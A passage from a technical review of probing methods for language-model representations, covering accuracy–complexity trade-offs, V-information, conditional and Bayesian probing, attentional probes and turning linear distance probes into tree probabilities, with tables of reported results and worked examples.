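The paper's other two measures don't need a prior. In the label-shuffled measure, a researcher shuffles the training labels, trains the probe on them, and records its accuracy on the same examples. A probe that can memorise more random labels counts as more complex. The fully shuffled measure also scrambles the order of the words, so the network computes its vectors from text without grammar. Both measures work for any kind of probe without changing how it trains. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that the online code can also compare different kinds of probe.

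In the label-shuffled data, three occurrences of "cat" may have three different tags, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks they would all have the same one. The probe can fit the shuffled labels only by memorising individual examples, so its accuracy on the training data is the relevant figure.

Scrambling the words tests how much a probe's memorisation depends on the structure of real sentences. It had almost no effect on part-of-speech probes on BERT, changing the hypervolumes by at most 0.01 in any language. In a separate test on English parsing, probes memorised much less from scrambled text.

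These measures depend on the representation, though not on a prior. FastText gives all three occurrences of "cat" the same vector, so a probe must give them the same tag. If their correct tags all differ, it can get only one right. BERT gives them three different vectors, so a large enough probe can get all three right. The same probe can therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText, which gives fastText an advantage. Control tasks have a similar problem.

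### Results for tags and edge labels

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For English they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 linear probes with different nuclear-norm penalties, 50 with different rank limits, and 50 MLPs. The MLPs had zero to five hidden layers, and those with zero were linear probes. The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags, with the nuclear norm capped at 400.

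| Complexity measure | Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Nuclear norm | English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Nuclear norm | Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Nuclear norm | Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Nuclear norm | Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Rank | Basque | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
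| Rank | English | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Rank | Finnish | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Rank | Marathi | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rank | Turkish | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Label-shuffled | Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Label-shuffled | English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Label-shuffled | Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Label-shuffled | Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
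| Label-shuffled | Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The paper reports that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at every nuclear norm. This can only be true of the two together, because one-hot vectors have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages and so cannot be more accurate at every norm. One-hot vectors are presumably more accurate than BERT with the simplest probes, and fastText with the rest. In English, the joint frontier consists of one-hot vectors for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones.

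The result also depends on using the nuclear norm to measure complexity. When rank is the measure, BERT has a larger hypervolume than fastText in Basque and Finnish. With label-shuffling, BERT is slightly ahead in Basque and level with fastText in Finnish. FastText leads on all three measures only in Turkish.

One possible reason is that the nuclear norm, like the codelength of a linear probe, depends on the scale of the vectors. If a network's vectors were ten times as long, the norm could fall to a tenth for the same predictions, and the whole curve would move to the left. BERT and fastText vectors need not have the same length, and the paper does not mention rescaling them. Rescaling the vectors does not change the rank, so comparing by rank is safer.

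### The cost of training the one-hot vectors

The comparison with one-hot vectors has a further problem. The network's vectors stayed fixed while the probes trained, but the one-hot vectors were trained along with the probe, as in the mutual-information experiments. The nuclear norm covers only W, so it leaves out any changes to the vectors. Doubling every one-hot vector and halving W would halve the norm without changing any predictions, and nothing in the training objective discourages this.

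Rank leaves out the same part of the probe's complexity. If the tags correspond to different points around a circle, training can point each word's vector towards the point for its usual tag. A W of rank 2 can then reproduce a complete lookup table, however many words and tags there are. Most of what the probe has learned is in the vectors, which neither measure counts.

The random vectors show how much this might matter. Like one-hot vectors, they identify only the word, but they do not change during training. Under the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors beat them by 0.22 in English and by 0.08 to 0.27 in the other four languages. Under label-shuffling, the two are level in English and the random vectors are ahead in the other four. This makes sense if label-shuffling counts the trained vectors towards the probe's complexity, because they also help it memorise random labels.

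The argument against simplicity alone is therefore weaker than it looks. One-hot vectors may do so well with simple probes partly because the vectors contain part of the probe, whose complexity isn't counted. A fair test would count the complexity of both the probe and the vectors, or compare BERT only with vectors that stay fixed.

### The call for harder tasks

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues instead argue from these results that part-of-speech tags and edge labels are too easy to show what contextual representations add. In the MLP experiments, probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as those with much more, so there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

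A lookup table also did well without any vectors. For tags, it used each word's most common tag in the training data. For edge labels, it looked up the pair of words, or a single word if the pair was new.

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 86% | 86% | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Edge labels | 67% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 58% |

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find each word's parent among all the words in the sentence. Their probe is a simplified version of a biaffine parser, a standard neural parser that scores every pair of words. The original parser first runs an LSTM, a recurrent network, over the sentence, which lets it combine information from different words. They removed the LSTM so that this information would have to come from the representation.

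One MLP converts each vector hᵢ into a vector for the word as a possible parent, and another converts it into a vector for the word as a possible child. The score for word i as the parent of word j is

lᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀW cⱼ

where pᵢ is the parent vector for word i and cⱼ is the child vector for word j. The parser turns the scores for all possible parents of j into probabilities and picks the most likely one. It does this separately for each word, so its answers need not form a tree. The accuracy is the unlabeled attachment score, the share of words whose parent is correct. For the label-shuffled measure, the researchers shuffled the parents within each sentence.

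| Parsing hypervolume | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

ALBERT also scored 0.57 in English, and RoBERTa scored 0.54. The difference between BERT's hypervolume and fastText's changes with the task when label-shuffling is the measure throughout.

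| BERT minus fastText | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Edge labels | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

In four of the five languages, BERT's lead is largest for parsing, though in Turkish it is barely larger than for edge labels. This supports the claim that the easier tasks hide much of the difference. The evidence is stronger because label-shuffling tends to favour fixed vectors.

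Marathi is the exception, and the paper does not explain why. The Marathi treebank has only a few hundred sentences, so even a modest probe can memorise much of the shuffled data and will count as complex. That would lower the hypervolume of every representation, BERT's most of all, because its vectors make memorising easier. A difference of 0.02 could also come from the random choice of probe settings. Because treebank size affects hypervolume, hypervolumes from different languages are not comparable, even with the same measure.

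The difference between BERT and fastText also reflects word order, not only syntactic knowledge. Without the LSTM, a parser that uses fastText has no information about word order. In "Ann fed the dog and the cat", both occurrences of "the" have the same vector, so the parser must choose the same parent for both, and at least one choice will be wrong. BERT's vectors contain each word's position as well as anything BERT has learned about grammar.

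The stripped parser's results show that syntax is much easier to extract from BERT than from fastText, but not how much of this comes from BERT's training. An untrained network that mixes in context would help to measure that, but the experiments did not include one. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, such a network accounted for 33 of the 50 UUAS points between ELMo's layer 0 and its first trained layer.

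The choice of probe also matters more for parsing. Linear probes were nearly as accurate as MLPs on tags and edge labels but clearly worse at parsing, which is a good reason to plot several probe families rather than fix one in advance. One-hot vectors were again the best for the simplest linear probes.

### Comparing different kinds of probe

Rank and nuclear norm cannot be used to compare a linear probe with one that works in a completely different way. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses a probe that switches off some of the network's weights to find a part that performs the task, rather than training a new classifier on the vectors as probes usually do. To compare this probe with an MLP, the paper plots accuracy against the number of bits needed to send each probe's parameters.

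A switch takes one bit, so making several weights share a switch gives a simpler probe. For the MLP, the researchers limited the rank of the hidden layer. The MLP's parameters are real numbers, and the bits needed to store each one depend on its range and precision. Using half as many bits would halve the MLP's complexity without necessarily changing its predictions, so the position of the two curves depends partly on the precision chosen. The variational code would set the precision during training, but it would again need a prior.

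The paper also repeats the test after resetting the network's weights to random values, both with and without its input word vectors. A good probe should be accurate on the trained network and inaccurate on the reset ones. The parsing experiment lacks this kind of baseline, which can be added to an accuracy–complexity plot as another curve.

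## The case for measuring what a given reader can use

Plotting accuracy against complexity doesn't show which level of complexity matters. Another approach is to specify a reader, such as a linear classifier or one component of the network, and count only the information that this reader could use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed this into a general measure called V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computing power could decipher them, but are useless to anyone without that power.

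### How V-information works

Let V be the set of functions that the reader may use to turn a representation into probabilities for the labels. In probing, V is the probe family. The V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that functions in V can reach or approach:

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f(t | r)], over all f in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity when the reader gets no representation. V-information is the difference between them:

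I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V must let the reader ignore the representation, which a linear classifier can do by setting its weights to zero and keeping only its constant terms. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normal noise of a suitable fixed size, V-information equals the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the regression explains.

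V-information cannot exceed mutual information if the reader can match the overall frequency of each label, as a linear classifier can. Otherwise, it can be larger. For example, suppose two labels are equally common, and the reader must always give one label or the other a probability of 0.99. Its cross-entropy is 3.33 bits with no representation and 0.01 bits with a representation that reveals the label. The V-information is therefore about 3.3 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit.

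### A scrambled label

Suppose a word's label is equally likely to be 0 (noun) or 1 (verb), and a coin toss sets a second bit, the key. The representation consists of the key and a scrambled bit, which equals the label if the key is 0 and the opposite of the label if the key is 1.

| Label | Key | Scrambled bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noun) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (verb) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (noun) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (verb) | 1 | 0 |

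The word is a verb exactly when the two bits differ, so the representation determines the label and the mutual information is 1 bit. But each bit by itself is 1 equally often for nouns and verbs. A linear classifier can only add up separate contributions from the two bits, so it can do no better than predict a 50% chance of a verb every time, and the V-information for linear classifiers is 0.

If a network layer then computes whether the bits differ and stores the answer, the linear classifier can read the label directly, so its V-information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information stays at 1 bit, because no computation on the representation can increase it. A classifier with one hidden layer could already compare the bits itself, so its V-information is 1 bit both before and after this step.

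BERT cannot add mutual information to a sentence, but it can add V-information for a limited reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power, and proposes a measure of the structure such an observer can learn from data.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the number of examples and on how well functions in V can fit random signs, a quantity similar to the label-shuffled measure of complexity. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. For a very expressive family, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

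### What a layer adds to the word itself

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Conditional probing* that training a probe to minimise cross-entropy already estimates V-information. They reject mutual information as the goal of probing because it cannot distinguish BERT's vectors from an arbitrary numbering of sentences.

Their own method addresses a problem with subtracting the score of a separate probe on context-free word vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues do with control functions. Suppose a layer identified the tags of ambiguous words like "love" but made other words hard to recognise. The layer would score below the word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contained information they lack.

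Conditional probing instead gives the probe the word vector B and the layer's vector R side by side. A second probe gets B and a row of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The two methods give the same answer for an unlimited reader, which can already recover the word from the contextual representation. A linear reader may not be able to do so in deeper layers. Conditional probing could also help with the negative gains over fastText in languages such as Basque, because it doesn't penalise a layer for making the word harder to recognise.

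Hewitt and colleagues used linear classifiers throughout. They measured how much information about parts of speech ELMo's first and second trained layers added beyond the word vectors. Separate probes gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so easier access to the word explains some of its advantage but apparently not all. For dependency labels, the lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

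RoBERTa-base has twelve contextual layers. The table shows how many bits of information the best layer and the last layer each add to the word vectors, calculated from the entropies in the paper's appendix.

| Property | Separate probes, best layer | Separate probes, layer 12 | Conditional, best layer | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
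| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Information about parts of speech falls by 20% between RoBERTa's best layer and its last when measured with separate probes, but by only 4% with conditional probing. The later layers therefore keep most of the information that context provides about a word's part of speech, and a linear probe mainly loses access to the information in the word itself. For dependency labels, the fall shrinks only from 14% to 10%, and for sentiment most of it remains.

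In theory, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the separate one, because a linear reader can ignore B. But it is lower for sentiment on ELMo's first trained layer (0.17 against 0.18), so the estimates contain small errors. The 0.044-bit difference for tags at RoBERTa's last layer is probably too large to be such an error.

These results matter for the common use of probes to find where in a network syntax is easiest to detect. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that the 56 such studies it examined most often name the middle layers. If those studies used probes without the word vectors, syntax may have been harder to detect in later layers partly because the words themselves were harder to recognise.

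### Comparing different data

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that conditional probing can mislead when researchers compare datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The right weight for each study depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the model has to infer. This variation was the main source of uncertainty in the training data, but in a second dataset the main source was noise within each study.

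Garg probed for the studies' total precision, using R² as the score. With a linear probe, the conditional gain over a simple baseline fell from 0.58 on the first dataset to 0.31 on the second, while the largest gain possible from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation supplied about 95% of the possible gain both times, so the lower gain doesn't show that it had become worse. Differences in the maximum don't affect the ranking of RoBERTa's layers, because every layer has the same maximum on the same data, but they could affect comparisons between languages.

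The model's own predictions did become worse, going from an error within 3% of the ideal on the first dataset to more than twice the ideal on the second. A representation can therefore remain almost as informative to a probe while the model makes much less accurate predictions from it.

### A reader with limited data

V-information assumes that the reader finds the best function in V, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop this assumption. Their reader starts with a prior over a probe's weights, updates it on N labelled examples, written d_N, and makes predictions by averaging over the weights that remain plausible. Bayesian mutual information is

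I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies of the reader's predictions, averaged over the true distribution. Under standard conditions, the value approaches V-information as N grows. If the reader's family also contains the true distribution, that limit is the mutual information.

Processing can help this reader even if the reader knows the correct formula for the label. In Pimentel and Cotterell's proof, R is a count y with mean m, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(m−y)). If m is 10 and y is 12, the probability is 0.88. A reader who does not know m, and considers 8, 10 and 12 equally likely, averages the probabilities for those three values (0.98, 0.88 and 0.50) and predicts 0.79. Subtracting m from every count beforehand lets the reader predict 0.88 without any examples. Because the subtraction is reversible, mutual information stays the same.

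The gain comes from the knowledge of m that the processing supplies. BERT could help a probe in the same way, because it was trained on much more text than a treebank contains.

A representation can also make this reader's predictions worse. Suppose the label and the representation are independent fair bits, but the reader's prior assigns a probability of 2/3 to their matching. The reader's cross-entropy is 1.085 bits with the representation and 1 bit without it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

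Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes for parts of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 dataset sizes, from one example to the whole treebank, and probes with zero to two hidden layers. In English, information was easier to extract from ALBERT's vectors than from BERT's or RoBERTa's. In the other languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText for parts of speech. Fixed random vectors were much less informative than fastText with little data but slowly approached it as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two representations that identify only the word.

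With very few examples of English dependency labels, Bayesian mutual information was negative for the three contextual models and positive for fastText. The paper's explanation is that high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior make overfitting easy. But the experiment approximated the Bayesian reader with the single most probable set of weights. Averaging over all plausible weights would usually give more cautious predictions, so the approximation may account for some of the negative values.

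*Pareto Probing* recommends harder tasks such as parsing because they depend more on context. Pimentel and Cotterell also dispute this recommendation, since even part-of-speech tagging is hard with little data. But scarce data makes tagging harder mostly because the probe has to learn words' usual tags from few examples. It doesn't make tagging depend more on context.

Their learning curves contain the same information as an online code. They prefer Bayesian mutual information because codelength and surplus description length grow without limit as the dataset grows. However, the surplus stays bounded if the probe eventually reaches the target loss.

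### A probe shaped like an attention head

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* treats a component of the network as the reader. It proposes giving the probe the same architecture as that component to find out how much information the component could extract. For a network's final layer, this means a linear classifier, the probe Alain and Bengio used.

The paper applies the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that compare different words directly. A head gives each pair of words a score,

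αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ)

where K and Q are matrices with 64 rows in the models tested. The head then turns each word's scores into positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The attentional probe has the same form, but it starts with random K and Q and learns them from annotated trees. It assigns a tree the probability

q(tree | r) = Π wᵢⱼ / Σ Π wᵢⱼ

The product covers the edges of one tree, and the sum covers all possible trees. A sentence of 15 words, the average in the English treebank, has 15¹⁴ possible trees, or about 3 × 10¹⁶. The matrix–tree theorem lets researchers compute the sum without listing every tree. Unlike the linear distance probe, this probe gives probabilities for directed trees, so researchers can measure its V-information in bits.

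A deep parser, used to estimate the mutual information, extracted 31.2 bits about the tree of an average English sentence. The table compares that estimate with the information the attentional probe extracted from its best layer in each model.

| Model | Best layer | V-information (bits) | Share of estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
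| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe extracted far less from an untrained BERT, so a head's architecture cannot recover most of the tree from arbitrary contextual vectors. The pattern was similar for multilingual BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

Another baseline, which used one matrix for both K and Q, extracted at most 23 bits in English. The paper calls it structural because it resembles Hewitt and Manning's probe. However, it scores pairs by the inner product of their mapped vectors, not the squared distance between them, so the 23 bits are not a result for the linear distance probe itself.

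The percentages are less certain than they look. They would be too high if the deep parser misses some information, and too low if the attentional probe is imperfectly trained. The paper also assumes that V-information cannot exceed mutual information, which is true only if the reader can match the overall frequencies of the trees. Each probe's V-entropy without the representation comes from a version that is given only word positions. If that version predicts trees badly, V-information goes up. This may favour the structural baseline, because its symmetric scores make it hard to learn which way edges usually point.

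The attentional probe shows that a head with suitable weights could extract most of the tree, but a real head learns its weights through training to predict missing words. When the tree formula used the weights from BERT's own heads, no head came close to producing syntax trees. Several heads might each handle part of the syntax, but the experiment did not test that. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

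### Who the reader should be

V-information does not settle how expressive a probe should be, because researchers can still disagree about V, the family of functions the reader can use. It supports the case for linear probes if V contains only linear functions, and becomes the mutual-information view if V contains all functions. Hewitt and colleagues do not recommend a particular family. They treat V as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and want researchers to justify it with reasons from outside the theory.

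Sutter and colleagues likewise advise linear alignment maps when a researcher has reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise expect some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same disagreement among neuroscientists about maps from brain activity to models, where some consider linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. The paper mentions non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally relevant variable non-linearly. That makes a linear reader a reasonable default, though researchers who mostly use linear maps would be unlikely to find a counterexample.

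The architectural principle gives a better reason for choosing a probe family, because the reader is part of the network. But a vector has several readers, including the next attention head and the entire rest of the network. The rest of the network matters more for the model's output, but is much harder to use as a probe. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* divides a probe's measured loss into four parts: the true conditional entropy, the loss caused by the limits of the probe family V, the loss caused by imperfect training, and sampling error. For a family as expressive as all of BERT, imperfect training would probably add more loss than V's limits, so the result would reflect how well the probe was trained more than what the reader can use.

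The choice of reader also matters when researchers compare networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as equivalent for a task if neither adds V-information to the other. Two representations can therefore differ for a limited reader but be equivalent for a more expressive one, as with the scrambled and unscrambled labels above.

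Some recent work avoids training a probe by using the language model's own output layer as the reader. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) applies the output layer to every hidden layer and measures how much the context changes the entropy. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) adapts the method to judge how reliable an answer is. If a layer gives each token of the answer a probability of 1/8 without the question and 1/2 with it, the layer contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits per token. The final score is the sum of the layers' contributions.

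This reader is a real part of the model, but the score is not strictly V-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that V-information for a single example can be negative if the reader predicts better without the input. The average cannot be negative, because the reader is allowed to ignore the input. A fixed output layer cannot ignore its input, so even its average score can be negative. Adding up scores across layers also counts the same information repeatedly. And because the output layer was trained to read only the last layer, it may miss information in earlier ones.

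## What a linear distance probe measures under each view

A measure in bits needs probabilities, but the linear distance probe produces only distances. UUAS counts recovered edges and DSpr compares rankings, so neither is an amount of information. Multiplying all the predicted distances by ten changes neither score, whereas a measure in bits would depend on how much probability the probe assigned to the correct tree.

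### Turning distances into tree probabilities

One way to get probabilities is to make a tree more probable the shorter its edges are. For an undirected tree t over the words of a sentence, let

q(t) = exp(−Σ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²) / Z

where the sum covers the edges of t, and Z is the total of the same exponential over all possible trees. The most probable tree is the minimum spanning tree, so this rule leaves UUAS as it was.

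Suppose the probe predicts squared distances of 1.1 between "old" and "cat", 0.9 between "cat" and "slept", and 2.2 between "old" and "slept". There are three possible trees connecting these three words.

| Edges | Sum of squared distances | exp(−sum) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| old–cat, cat–slept | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.62 |
| cat–slept, old–slept | 3.1 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| old–cat, old–slept | 3.3 | 0.037 | 0.17 |

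The first tree is correct, and sending it takes −log₂ 0.62 = 0.68 bits. A uniform code over the three trees takes 1.58 bits.

Listing the trees soon becomes impossible, because n words have n^(n−2) undirected trees, or about 4 × 10²⁸ for 23 words. The matrix–tree theorem gives Z without a list. Each pair of words has the weight exp(−squared distance). The matrix has minus these weights off the diagonal and, on the diagonal, the sum of each word's weights. Z is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting one word's row and column. Deleting "slept" gives 0.444 × 0.739 − 0.333² = 0.217, which is the total of the table's third column.

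In the four-word example from the beginning, where the probe recovered two of three edges, the rule gives the true tree a probability of 0.13. Sending that tree takes 2.90 bits, compared with 4 bits for a uniform code over 16 trees. The probe therefore saves 1.10 bits even though its best guess is wrong.

That figure depends on the scale of the distances. Multiplying them by 3 shortens the code to 2.29 bits, but multiplying them by 10 lengthens it to 4.42 bits, which is longer than the uniform code. The probe needs a scale factor fitted on training data before its code length is very informative.

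A probe can get a higher score by predicting inaccurate distances than by predicting exact ones. Predicting the exact distances of 1, 1 and 2 for the three-word sentence would give the correct tree a probability of only 0.58. Predicting 10 instead of 2 for the unlinked pair would raise this to more than 0.999. Training B on tree probabilities would therefore increase the predicted distance between unlinked words, whether they were two edges apart or ten. Hall Maudslay and colleagues made the same point about their perceptron parser, which can succeed by marking each pair as near or far. Its loss also adds up the distances along a tree's edges.

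Hewitt and Manning wanted to test whether every pair of words has the right distance, which is stricter than testing whether the distances identify the tree. Fitting only a scale factor keeps the linear map B that they trained for this test. Retraining B instead measures how well squared distances can identify trees.

Another fix would keep the original loss. Minimising absolute errors is equivalent to assuming that they follow a Laplace distribution of fixed width. Restricting that distribution to whole numbers gives each true distance a probability. But this method would encode all 253 distances in a 23-word sentence separately, although the 22 edges of its syntax tree determine them all.

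### Published versions of the construction

A statistics paper, *Bayesian Spanning Tree* (Duan and Dunson, 2021), already uses the same formula to estimate which of many measured variables, such as the channels of a brain recording, depend on one another. Each variable is a vector of measurements. The probability of a tree is proportional to the exponential of minus half the sum of its squared edge lengths, each divided by a variance σ². Setting every variance to ½ and treating all trees as equally likely in advance gives the rule above, with the mapped vectors Bhᵢ in place of the measurements.

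Two of Duan and Dunson's additions could be useful for probing. First, they let the variance differ between edges, because connecting every point may require a few long edges. Coenen and colleagues found that BERT's edges also differ in length, but fitting these variances would make the probe more expressive. Second, Duan and Dunson allow a prior that is a product of one factor per edge, for example to favour links between neighbouring brain regions. In a sentence, such a prior could favour links between nearby words, and the matrix–tree theorem would still give Z.

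Distributions of this kind are common elsewhere. *Expectation and Variance of the Degree of a Node in Random Spanning Trees* (2024) describes them as Gibbs distributions, where a tree's energy is minus the logarithm of its weight. *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* (2020) gives versions of the theorem for directed dependency trees, including trees with a single root. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) uses the undirected version and obtains each edge's probability by differentiating log Z. In the three-word example, these probabilities measure the probe's confidence in each edge, and they are 0.83 for cat–slept, 0.79 for old–cat and 0.38 for old–slept.

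No published study appears to have applied the construction to the linear distance probe itself. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) comes close. It converts the probe's distances into scores for directed edges, with longer distances scoring lower, and uses the depth probe to rule out edges from child to parent. An algorithm then finds the highest-scoring tree, but the scores are not probabilities. The attentional probe in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* gives tree probabilities, but it scores pairs with inner products rather than distances.

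### One probe, different reports

If the probe assigns probabilities to trees, it has a cross-entropy C, and a supporter of the mutual-information view could report H(T) − C as a lower bound on the vectors' information about the undirected tree T. The bound is loose because a deep parser can use the vectors in many ways that squared distances cannot, so a supporter of this view would replace the probe with the parser.

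The entropy of English syntax trees, H(T), is also unknown. It can be estimated by the cross-entropy of a model that predicts trees without seeing the vectors, but this is at or above H(T). Subtracting C from it may therefore give more than the true mutual information, so the result is not a guaranteed lower bound. When researchers compare two networks on the same trees, H(T) cancels and they don't need to estimate it. The difference in C then gives the exact difference between the two bounds, but this could have the opposite sign to the difference in mutual information.

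For V-information, the probe family V is the set of tree distributions that a matrix B with at most k rows can produce. V-information cannot fall as k grows, because a larger matrix can produce every distribution that a smaller one can. It is also the same for two networks whose vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, such as a change of scale, because B can undo the map.

The baseline for V-information is a reader who receives the same vector for every word. All distances are then zero, so the reader must treat all trees as equally likely, and encoding the tree of a 15-word sentence takes 13 × log₂ 15, or 50.8 bits. Real trees are much more predictable because about half of neighbouring word pairs share an edge, so much of the apparent V-information would come from learning to link neighbours. Giving the reader a prior that favours short links, both with and without the vectors,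 would remove this part. This matters in practice because Vigneaux and colleagues found that, in all five of their models, the probe's accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of separation and then levels off.

A codelength for trees also depends on how hard B is to find. The online codelength would reflect how many annotated sentences the probe needs, which V-information does not. Rotating the mapped vectors changes no distances, so many matrices B define the same probe. A variational code that selects one of them uses bits to specify a choice that doesn't affect the predictions, and so overstates the probe's complexity. Transforming the network's vectors can change either codelength, because the prior or the training procedure favors some matrices over others.

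Under the Pareto view, researchers should report a curve of accuracy against complexity. Hewitt and Manning had already done most of the work needed for this curve, but not for the reports required under the other views.

### The rank experiment

To find out how compactly the networks store syntax, Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different numbers of rows in B. When B has k rows, it maps each word to k numbers, so the trees have to fit into k dimensions. UUAS rose with k up to about 64 or 128, then stopped improving. ELMo and BERT-large use 1,024-dimensional vectors and BERT-base uses 768-dimensional ones, so the probe needed between a sixteenth and a sixth of the available dimensions.

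On a plot of accuracy against rank, probes with a rank above 64 or 128 are not on the Pareto frontier, because simpler probes are just as accurate. The curve therefore supports a limit of 64 or 128 rows more directly than a general preference for simple probes does. The curves for stripped biaffine parsers measure complexity by memorisation instead of rank, so they cannot be plotted on the same axis.

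Hewitt and Manning found it curious that all three models needed about the same rank, but did not explain why. The limit may come from the trees, since an exact tree for almost any newspaper sentence fits into 64 dimensions, whichever network supplies the vectors. This cannot be the full explanation, because a single map has to serve every sentence, and nothing guarantees that different sentences can share the same 64 directions. It would help to plot accuracy against rank for the untrained recurrent layer. If the curve levelled off at the same rank but at a lower accuracy, the rank would be little evidence of what ELMo and BERT had learned.

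### How much a linear map can fit

For a single sentence, a linear map can produce any tree over the words if their vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can send independent vectors to any chosen points, and the construction by Coenen and colleagues supplies suitable points for every tree.

In the clearest case, the four words of "The old cat slept" have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying B by a word's vector gives the corresponding column of B, so one can get the correct tree by writing each word's coordinates into its column.

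| | The | old | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe can fit any other tree over the four words with different columns, so a perfect score on one sentence is no evidence that the network represents syntax.

The probe has to use the same matrix B for the entire corpus, which is much harder than fitting a single sentence. *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) reports 43,948 sentences and about a million words in its copy of the Penn Treebank, or roughly 23 words per sentence. The distances depend only on differences between word vectors in the same sentence, and 23 words have at most 22 independent differences. In BERT-base's 768 dimensions, one B could fit arbitrary trees for 34 such sentences exactly if all 748 differences (34 × 22) were independent.

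A limit in the other direction comes from counting unknowns. The predicted squared distance is

(hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ)

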